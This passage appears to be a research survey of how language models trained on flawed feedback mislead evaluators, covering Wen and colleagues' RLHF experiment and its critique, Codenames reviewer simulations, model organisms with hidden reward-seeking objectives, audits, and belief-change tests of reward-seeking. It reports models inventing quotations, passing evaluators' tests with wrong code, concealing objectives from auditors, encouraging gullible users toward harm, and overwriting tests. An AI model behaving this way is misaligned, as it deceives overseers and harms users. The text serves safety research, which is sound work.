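If *c* stays constant, the changes in *f* and *a* are

change in *f* = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − *c*)

change in *a* = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2*c*.

Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong outputs. About half of the answers about stories were correct, so with the general reward model, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for correct ones. With the task-specific reward model, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for correct ones. In programming, where about 35% of the programs were correct, approval rose by 22 points for wrong programs and hardly changed for correct ones.

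There is stronger evidence that reviewers approved more of the wrong outputs than that they approved more outputs overall. With 250 independent verdicts on each version of a model, a difference in approval has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 6-point rise could be due to chance. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved is based on only about 100 questions per setting, but it rose by 18 to 24 points, about three times the standard error.

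Wen and colleagues also checked that the result did not come from a few easily misled evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

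The answer key for the story questions covers only the choice of option, so an answer with the right option counts as correct even if it's supported by an invented quotation. The comparison therefore can't detect an increase in bad arguments for right answers.

### A comparison model trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness to test whether the flawed rewards were responsible. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also wrongly approved far fewer outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This comparison used 160 of the original 250 questions.

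These models are the twins described among the controls in the theory section. Because they improved, lack of ability does not fully explain why correctness stalled under the flawed rewards. The comparison also shows that how persuasive wrong outputs become under reinforcement learning depends on the reward.

This comparison does not isolate the reward model's mistakes, however. The flawed reward favored persuasive arguments, but on the story questions the correctness reward ignored arguments entirely. Training on the correctness reward therefore produced unconvincing arguments, and people often chose "unsure" instead of approving or rejecting the answer. A better comparison would use a reward for arguments that a careful reader had checked against the story. If those arguments persuaded people only when they supported the right answer, the problem would be the flawed reward, not training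 on arguments as such.

### How wrong outputs persuaded people

The evaluators explained their verdicts, which gave Wen and colleagues some idea of what had changed. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the model chose the same wrong answer before and after training. Before training, it argued vaguely that publishers would save money. Afterwards, it presented invented economic statistics as quotations, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

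The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their reasoning errors were harder to spot. The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up.

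In programming, wrong programs from before training often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. In the examples the researchers describe, wrong programs from after training passed all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five. In one pair, only the later program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on testing.

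Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict and exploit the tests people write. The programs do exploit those tests, but the policy may not have predicted them. It was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and people also write simple tests. A policy that learned to pass simple tests would fool these evaluators even if it had no representation of a programmer. The reward for this task included no human verdicts, so training never directly reinforced predicting what a programmer would approve.

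For the story questions, the higher approval from real readers doesn't show that the policy was aiming for approval. Such an aim could have helped it earn reward, since the reward models were trained on human judgments, but for the same reason, a habit learned from those models should also raise approval from human readers.

### A probe that failed to transfer

Wen and colleagues then asked whether a method for detecting intentionally planted bad behavior would work on their model. Earlier researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues had detected this model's bad programs with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

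The original probe needs only two training examples, one in which an AI says that it is helpful and one in which it says that it isn't. The difference between the network's activations on the two examples gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new response's activations lie along it. Wen and colleagues replaced this probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings.

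They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. The earlier probe had scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but this one did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues trained.

This means that a probe that works on a sleeper agent may not work on a model that became misleading through ordinary preference training. It does not show whether the trained model intended to mislead. The probe might have measured the wrong thing, or the model may not have known that its outputs were wrong, leaving no knowledge of the error for any probe to find. A more informative check would train a probe only on errors that the model could recognize when asked about them separately.

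### What the training reward could judge

A central issue in later criticism of the story experiment was whether the policy could have known the right answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to build on the experiment and first re-ran its code. Their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of the questions. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

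Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The code cut the prompt to about 480 tokens, a small fraction of a typical story. They used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of cases as insufficient.

The reward models had even less information. Each received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but none of the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one or check whether an answer was right. An appendix to the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, which do not include the story, but the paper never discusses the omission.

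With this setup, a policy cannot learn the right answer to most questions and gains nothing from expressing uncertainty, so its best strategy is to pick an option and defend it well. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment shows the effects of a faulty training setup and provides little evidence about standard preference training. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

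They tested this argument with the general reward model and the story questions. With nearly the original settings, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1 because it can process much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Training with this reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72% as the training reward rose.

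In a further run, the researchers removed the story information again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that reward hacking disappeared here too, because they define it as training reward rising while accuracy falls. But a gap between reward and accuracy also opens when reward rises and accuracy stalls, and Wen and colleagues had claimed only that correctness barely improved, so this run still resembles the original finding. The large difference between the two runs comes from the story information. The researchers restored it to the policy and the reward model at the same time, so it is unclear how much each needed it.

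Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward model. Their improved policy still answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly, and people might find those answers more convincing than the wrong answers from before training. The repair shows that training on this kind of reward can improve accuracy when the necessary information is available, but it does not show that the remaining errors are easy to spot.

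Their criticism of the programming experiment is weaker. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why they became harder to read. The critics made only exploratory checks of this explanation and did not retrain the programming policy.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They describe the behavior as unintended because they did not set out to train deception, but they concede that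 intention is a matter of degree.

Wen's team took this idea from debate research, and Chandna and colleagues had already pointed out that the judges in that research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A commenter on the forum also objects that the original paper presented its training as standard practice and that later papers cite it as a natural example.

This dispute is about the experimenters' intentions, not the model's. On most story questions, the model lacked the information to work out the right answer, so it could not have concealed an answer it knew. It might still have guessed confidently to win approval, but a habit of choosing one letter and defending it would have produced the same responses.

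The comparison model trained on correctness complicates the critics' explanation. If it received the same shortened stories, its higher accuracy must have come from the minority of questions it could answer or from clues in the wording of the options. Either way, higher accuracy was possible than the flawed rewards encouraged. The original human result is still valid as a measurement, since people who had the stories did approve more wrong answers, but it is much less certain what that result shows about ordinary preference training.

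### Simulated reviewers with known flaws

Human studies are slow, and researchers rarely know exactly why a person made a mistake. One set of experiments avoided both problems by training models to play a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model gives a one-word clue for six good words and four bad ones. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

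During training, the reviewer is another program, which predicts this score with a known flaw. For example, a negligent reviewer overlooks two of the four bad words. Suppose the clue "fruit" is meant for *apple*, *pear* and *plum*, but one of the bad words is *lemon*. A reviewer that overlooks *lemon* predicts three correct guesses. If the guessing program ranks *lemon* above all three, the true score is zero.

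The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 against such reviewers. When the reviewer had a flaw that the training method did not correct, the score the reviewer gave kept rising while the true score tended to level off. The researchers did not have to fit a reward model to human judgments, and the program computed the true score exactly, so errors in the gold evaluator cannot explain the gap.

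They also tried rewarding the model for misleading the reviewer:

reward = reviewer's score + α × (reviewer's score − reference score).

The reference score comes from a reviewer without the flaw, and α sets the size of the bonus for misleading the flawed reviewer. Suppose both reviewers give one clue a 3, but the flawed reviewer gives a second clue a 3 and the reference reviewer gives it a 1. Both clues earn 3 without the bonus, but when α = 0.375 the second, misleading clue earns 3.75, so training favors it.

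With this bonus, the true score rose at first and then fell. In one comparison with a mildly negligent reviewer, setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the reviewer's score by only 0.05, so the reviewer's score alone would barely have shown the drop.

The runs with a bonus are stress tests rather than held-out tests, because the reference score helped determine the reward. They show how much damage a model could do if training rewarded it for exploiting the reviewer. The runs without a bonus are closer to ordinary training, in which nothing directly rewards a model for being wrong.

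The researchers also applied best-of-n sampling to random clues. For a similar amount of optimization, this exploited the reviewer more than the trained language models did. Selection alone can therefore produce bad clues, so even in the stress tests, bad clues are not evidence that the model had a general aim to mislead.

### Helping the reviewer find mistakes

The same researchers then tested whether other models could make up for the reviewer's flaws. In consultancy, the model lists the words its clue is meant for, and the reviewer checks only those words against the bad ones. This helps a lazy reviewer who would not have searched through all the good words. In another method, a second model criticizes the clue by naming a bad word that the guessing program might choose first. The reviewer only has to decide whether the criticism is right, so it no longer matters if they would have overlooked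 that word.

The critique method is essentially a single-turn debate. Bowman and colleagues explain that in the general form of debate, a model argues for and against a proposed answer, and a person uses the arguments to decide. In Codenames, critiques fully corrected for negligence, making the training runs identical to those with a careful reviewer. This result follows from how the researchers wrote the programs, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how well debate would work with people.

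When consultancy did not correct a reviewer's flaw, misleading the reviewer still took more effort than under the basic method. Even with a more negligent reviewer and α doubled to 0.75, the true score fell by only about 0.3 words. However, models learned more slowly with consultancy and critiques. With careful reviewers, the basic method reached a true score of about 3.3 words in half as many training steps, compared with 3.1 for consultancy and 2.95 for critiques. Critiques needed much less work from the reviewer, about 2.3 comparisons per clue instead of 9.

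Neither method helped with biased reviewers, who misjudge how similar two words are even when they look at the right pair. In the story example, such a reviewer would be a hurried reader who still accepts a misleading quotation after someone points out the problem. A critic can find the quotation for the reader, but the reader must still judge it correctly. Similarly, a tool that verifies quotations would have exposed the invented quotations in Wen's experiment but not the real passages taken out of context.

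In debate, a persuasive argument for a falsehood may also show only that the model has learned its assigned role. Bowman and colleagues note that a model assigned to defend the wrong answer is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for it. A useful held-out test therefore measures whether the human judge's final verdicts become more accurate, according to an answer key, as the debaters learn to win, rather than comparing a debater's win rate with the truth.

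Prover-verifier training raises a further problem because the evaluator also learns. A prover writes solutions, and a weaker verifier learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The verifier usually trains on an answer key, so its growing agreement with the key is partly a result of that training. Testing it on new problems would show whether it had learned more than the training answers. To find out whether the solutions had also become easier for people to check, researchers would need to compare the key with verdicts from reviewers who took no part in training. If those reviewers became better at both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones, the prover would have learned to write checkable solutions, whatever its motive.

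## Models deliberately trained to please their evaluator

Before doctors rely on a blood test, researchers try it on patients known to have the disease, to measure how often it detects the disease, and on patients known not to have it, to measure how often it gives a false alarm. A test for approval-seeking needs the same two figures. The earlier example used invented figures for both, and nobody can measure the real ones using models whose motives are unknown.

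Researchers therefore train some models to have a known trait. They call these model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### A model that knows what its evaluator likes

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

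Both teams began with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it acts as if their claims were true. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and penalizing health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

The teams then trained the model to act on all but five of these biases. The model had read that reward models have the other five, but training never rewarded it for exploiting them.

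For the second stage, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six responses to each prompt, four of them with instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A classifier scored each response by the number of biases it exploited. The researchers then used DPO to favor the two highest-scoring responses over the two lowest-scoring. They removed every example the classifier linked to a held-out bias.

After DPO, the model exploited both the rewarded biases and the five held-out ones more often. A second version, trained only to imitate the high-reward responses, exploited the rewarded biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before this training. The researchers suggest that their filter missed some responses that could have used a held-out bias but didn't, and that imitation taught the model to leave it out. DPO would largely avoid this problem because it learns from the difference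 between two responses, and usually neither used the held-out bias.

### Why unrewarded biases are informative

Suppose training rewards chocolate in recipes but never rewards asking sports fans about their favorite team. If reinforcement only builds habits, the model should add more chocolate but have no reason to start asking about teams. A model that does whatever it believes reward models like should do both. Extra chocolate alone would fit either explanation, so the sports questions are better evidence that the model aims to please reward models.

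These results are not conclusive. All 52 biases came from the same set of documents, so the model might have learned a broader habit of doing the odd things those documents describe, regardless of who was supposed to like them.

In a further test of this possibility, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model, and others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The researchers then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In the original model, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the gap between how often it followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed those of other sources grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama version, the increase was small and the confidence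 intervals largely overlapped. The evidence that the model aims to please reward models specifically is therefore stronger for the original.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, and also when it processed the documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had connected many of the biases instead of learning a separate habit for each. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is uncertain.

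Whether exploitation spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models trained on examples of 13 ways to exploit the program that checks their code, then tested on 13 new ones. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%, so the models differed mostly in inclination rather than ability. Even GPT-OSS may have learned only a general habit of looking for weaknesses in code.

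An earlier experiment tested whether minor gaming leads to more serious gaming. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly sophisticated gaming. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that this increased gaming on the remaining tasks, where training had not rewarded it, and could even lead a model to alter its own reward function.

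### Searching for the aim without being told

Marks and colleagues also gave their model to four teams that did not know its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques in the audit.

Another technique asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its objective when it answered as an assistant, and this technique avoids that role. The technique revealed information about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, while asking the model to complete a description of an assistant's strange behavior did so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost always failed on the Llama version, which had also been trained to resist questions about its objective.

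A held-out evaluator would have marked down an onion soup recipe for including chocolate, but the score would not have shown the teams why the chocolate was there. When a user asked the Llama model about its odd habits before it was trained in concealment, it replied that they came from biases in the reward models used to train it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and excessive deference to users. An AI investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With only ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that generated many varied text openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary replies. The investigator found deference in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 of 64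 when it could read summaries of automated test conversations. A guess counted as correct if it named the behavior, even if it did not identify the motive.

### Training on documents about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking is enough to make it reward hack. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set claimed that Claude always exploits its reward when it can, and the other that it never does. Neither set contained an example of the behavior. The team trained several models on each set and tested them on tasks that created an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

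| Model | Documents | Responses with reward hacking | Reasoning about maximizing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the main series | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| | Claude always hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| | Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| | Claude always hacks | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| | Claude never hacks | 2.9% | 0.3% |

More serious hacking was much rarer. After light training in how to format answers, the Haiku model that had read documents saying Claude always hacks tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without the documents, the model tried in 0.02% of cases. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero, although smaller increases in flattery and mild reward hacking sometimes remained.

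These results, which Hu and colleagues describe as preliminary, show that beliefs about how AI models behave can change a model's behavior. They are weaker evidence that reward was the models' goal, because the documents described Claude itself and a model could imitate the character they described. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by writing documents that describe only what graders and other authorities prefer, not how a model responds.

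In a follow-up experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward and trained them on tasks where both honest solutions and exploits earned reward. All the models began to exploit the reward more often, but those earlier trained on text describing Claude as always hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Models trained with the same rewards can therefore exploit them, and so show a gap, while reasoning differently.

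### How to calibrate the gap

Testing whether a gap can reveal approval-seeking would require at least three models built from the same starting model. The first would be a known approval-seeker. The second would have the same rewarded habits but no tendency to exploit a newly described flaw. The third would be trained for just as long with an evaluator that lacks the flaw, to show how much of the gap comes from training in general. The same held-out evaluator would score all three.

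From the definition of the gap, the approval-seeker's gap minus the habit model's gap equals

(difference in trained-on gains) − (difference in held-out gains).

If the researcher compares the two models when they have gained equally on the trained-on score, the first term is zero, so the approval-seeker has a larger gap only if it has gained less quality than the habit model. But it might have gained more quality, for example by exploiting the evaluator only where an honest answer would score badly.

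The researcher should therefore also add a new flaw to the training evaluator, tell the models about it and measure the gap again without further training. These invented figures show a result that would separate the three models.

| Model | Gap on familiar prompts, in points | Gap after reading about a new flaw, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeker | 20 | 15 |
| Habits only | 20 | 2 |
| Clean | 2 | 2 |

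In this example, the ordinary gap shows that two of the models exploit their evaluator, but only the second measurement shows which of those two responds to what the evaluator rewards.

One model of each kind would not be enough to estimate error rates. If 90% of approval-seekers and 80% of habit models show a gap, as in the earlier example, a comparison of 20 models of each kind would have a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 100 models of each kind. Training that many models is a lot of work, but AuditBench already contains 56.

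Models with the trait in different strengths would also help. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research ideas that followed Højmark's paper, points out that each model organism in that work answered only one yes-or-no question. It suggests building models with an adjustable parameter. A method from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, might provide one:

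new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

The model is unchanged at *q* = 0 and shows the full effect of the training at *q* = 1. If intermediate values produce intermediate amounts of approval-seeking, a good test should give higher readings as *q* rises.

A brief literature search found no study that scored all three kinds of model with the same held-out evaluator. The replication of Marks's experiment nearly provides all three. Its DPO version exploits unrewarded biases, its imitation version mostly exploits rewarded ones, and the original Llama is clean. But the imitation version was also trained on the documents, and it exploited even the rewarded biases less than the DPO version did.

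The nearest experiment is in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), who trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with and without a loophole, then used a verifier without the loophole to identify the exploits. In one version, the training verifier accepted any negative number as correct, and models learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. The experiment provides models known to exploit a loophole and models trained without one, but no known approval-seeker, since adding the minus sign could be a habit rather than an attempt to please the verifier.

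The held-out evaluator needs calibrating too. EleutherAI measured the gap between an exploitable verifier and a secure one, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had missed. A held-out evaluator can also miss real hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, reports three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the general problem.

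### Whether planted traits resemble acquired ones

A test that works on a model deliberately trained to have a trait may fail on one that acquires the trait in ordinary training, because the two models may differ. A possible example is the probe that detected sleeper agents but did little better than guessing on Wen's model.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern with 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily interpretability tools found a quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire them.

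One reason is that training on a single narrow topic can leave obvious marks inside a model, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports from 33 model organisms. The problem also affects tools that work only by prompting the model. In AuditBench, the investigator's best tools were of this kind, and they helped much more on models trained with synthetic documents than on models trained with demonstrations of the behavior.

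Planting a trait can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 released models with hidden decision rules and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. A held-out evaluator would penalize this damage, and the resulting gap could look like a sign of the planted trait. But damage doesn't always make a trait easier to detect. One interpretability tool recovered the hidden rules better from models that had kept more of their general ability. A test that fails on a planted trait may therefore still work on a natural one.

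Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. They accept part of the objection, conceding that the models probably learned surface patterns rather than deep preferences because there was so little training data.

Researchers can instead let the trait develop under conditions close to ordinary training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learn to reward hack on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Some of the models were first trained on documents about reward hacking. The post argues that such models are plausible because adding these documents changes training very little, and developers' training text may already include similar ones. The models hacked consistently, but broader misalignment appeared only in some tests.

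Redwood Research also trained two models with rewards for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. When Højmark and colleagues changed what these models believed about the grader, both generally responded more strongly than the unmodified versions did. This supports the view that reward hacking can develop into approval-seeking even when no one deliberately trains for it.

However, researchers can be less certain that a model has a trait when the trait develops more naturally. The edited files show that Redwood's models hack, but researchers have to infer the motive, and the models' written reasoning may not reveal it. When the reproduction of MacDiarmid's experiment included a KL penalty, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Before using such a model as a known approval-seeker, researchers would need to test it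 on flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

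## Experiments that change what a model believes about its evaluator

In the story example, the developer stored the careful reader's verdicts without using them. The model had no way of knowing this reader existed, so it couldn't tailor its answers to that reader. The careful reader's score therefore measures how good the answers were, but it is weak evidence of whether the model wrote them to suit what it believed about the hurried reader.

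A more direct experiment would keep the story and the question the same and change only what the model believes about its reader. One copy of the model might believe that the reader rewards quotations, and another that the reader rewards short paraphrases. If the model merely has a habit of quoting, both copies should quote about equally often, but if it writes for the reader, the first copy should quote more.

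### A model that treats users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model that could tell some of its evaluators apart. They started with the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it in several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

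In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and did not reward this encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice.

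A held-out reviewer from the independent group would see no gap. If this reviewer chatted with the model, the model would detect the cues it had learned to associate with independent users and give responsible advice. The reviewer would approve, as would the independent users whose ratings were used in training.

A reviewer who reads other people's conversations could see the problem, but averaging over all conversations would hide most of it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations are with gameable users. Before training, the reviewer approves of all 20 and the users approve of none. After training, these ratings are reversed. On those 20 conversations, the users' approval has risen by 100 points and the reviewer's has fallen by 100, which makes a gap of 200 points. Over all 1,000 conversations, the gap is only 4 points. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of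 seeing none of the harmful ones.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran them on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

This behavior depends on who is judging, but it isn't necessarily approval-seeking. Training rewarded encouragement for one kind of user and not for the other, so the model could have learned a separate habit for each. The researchers also took a model trained with 10% gameable users, but not trained on written reasoning, and had it reason in writing. Its reasoning sometimes included the correct explanation for treating the two kinds of user differently, and usually presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

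To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to convince the model that dependent users had begun to reward blunt advice, without letting it practice on them. The model would keep encouraging these users if it did so out of habit, but would stop if it was acting on its beliefs about them.

Paid annotators are harder to target individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. The same applies to the automated graders used for coding tasks, so it is natural for experiments to vary the model's general beliefs about graders.

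### Stating the belief in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, study approval-seeking, which they call reward-seeking. They measure its degree by how much a model's behavior changes when its belief about the grader changes. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor that watches a released model. The result applies only to the kind of task tested, since a model might rely on habits in conversation but think about graders when it writes code.

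The easiest way to change a belief is to state it in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, who wrote *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), give an example in their shorter account for OpenAI's blog. They asked a late checkpoint, or saved copy, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt seemed to reveal a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

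Telling a model that its grader and user want different things can expose approval-seeking, but a capable model may recognize the prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. A model that sides with the user because it thinks the real grader wants that is still seeking approval, but the test would score it as loyal to the user.

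Højmark and colleagues tried the prompting method on an early and a late o3 checkpoint, and both shifted toward the grader's stated preferences in nearly every condition. But the shift was no larger at the late checkpoint, and in many comparisons it was smaller. The researchers had expected it to grow, as it did when they changed the belief through training, so they concluded that prompting cannot rank checkpoints.

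The disagreement between the two methods does not by itself show which is right, but there are better reasons to distrust the prompts. The models often ignored the stated preferences unless the researchers also told them to think about each authority, and the size of the shift depended on where in the prompt they appeared. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make its shifts smaller regardless of its motives.

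### Giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences

The main experiment uses synthetic document finetuning to change what the model believes about its evaluator. Marks and colleagues used the same method to teach a model about the biases of reward models. Because the model learns the belief from the documents, the evaluation prompt can contain an ordinary task, with no conflict for the model to notice.

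Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single authority. They took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model began to use them. In its reasoning, it inferred that leadership must want list comprehensions too because leadership cared about complying with EU law.

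The researchers call this belief transfer. It made their first measurements useless, because every model they tested shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Even a model with no interest in approval might learn that graders reward list comprehensions, infer that users must like them, and write them to help the user.

One experiment gave the grader and the developer opposite preferences to separate a wish to please the grader from a wish to serve the developer. One copy of the model read that the grader wants list comprehensions and the developer wants ordinary loops, and another copy read the reverse. If the first copy uses more list comprehensions than the second, a wish to serve the developer can't explain the difference, provided that both copies remember what the developer wants.

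The team used four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership (as the developer) and EU law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on how a model writes code. The preferences concerned choices that don't make a program more or less correct: whether to use list comprehensions or loops, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop when something fails.

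For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One is an invented transcript of a company meeting that presents double quotation marks as a commitment from the company's leadership. Each copy of the model trained on 9,200 documents, half for each authority, with the amount of text closely matched.

In Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, the measure is a simple difference between two rates:

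grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the developer wants the opposite − rate of *f* when the developer wants *f* and the grader wants the opposite.

Here *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions. This grader gap compares two copies of a model and involves no judgment of quality, so it differs from the gap between a trained-on score and a held-out score.

The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds. Højmark and colleagues replace each rate R with log(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. A rise from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a change of 2.5. If a feature appears in *k* of *n* responses, they set R to (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which keeps the log-odds finite when the feature appears in all of the responses or none.

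A simplified model makes it clearer what this gap measures. Suppose that the belief that the grader wants a feature raises the feature's log-odds by *g*, and the belief that the grader wants the opposite lowers them by *g*. Let *d* be the same quantity for the developer, and let *b* be the log-odds that the two copies would share without these preferences. Then

log-odds when the grader wants *f* = *b* + *g* − *d*

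log-odds when the developer wants *f* = *b* − *g* + *d*

grader gap = 2(*g* − *d*).

The shared term *b* cancels, along with any side effect of the documents that is the same in both copies. But the gap depends on the difference between the grader's influence and the developer's. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences the model or that both influence it equally. A growing gap could mean that the grader's influence is increasing or that the developer's is decreasing.

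### Three models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each model, they put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a workspace whose documents described conflicting preferences, and told it to side with the target authority. They kept the attempts where it complied and removed any mention of the instruction from the reasoning, so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own aim. They then trained gpt-oss-120b on these edited attempts.

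Before the belief experiment, the three models named their target authority in 99%, 82% and 94% of answers about whom they try to satisfy. They acted on its wishes in 67% to 72% of new scenarios.

On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three models. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, the grader-pleasing model favored the grader by 81 percentage points. The method also worked on three other kinds of coding task for the models that pleased graders and leadership, but on those tasks the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

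The researchers attribute this result to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned toward the grader. Training had to overcome that tendency, and the user-pleasing model had learned its target least well, though it had still moved toward users compared with the original.

This explanation is plausible, but it limits how the test can be used. A model that names users as its target 82% of the time can still show a gap in favor of the grader, so a positive gap does not prove that a model mainly aims to please graders. The measure is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model, because the documents are the same for both and the starting tendency is visible.

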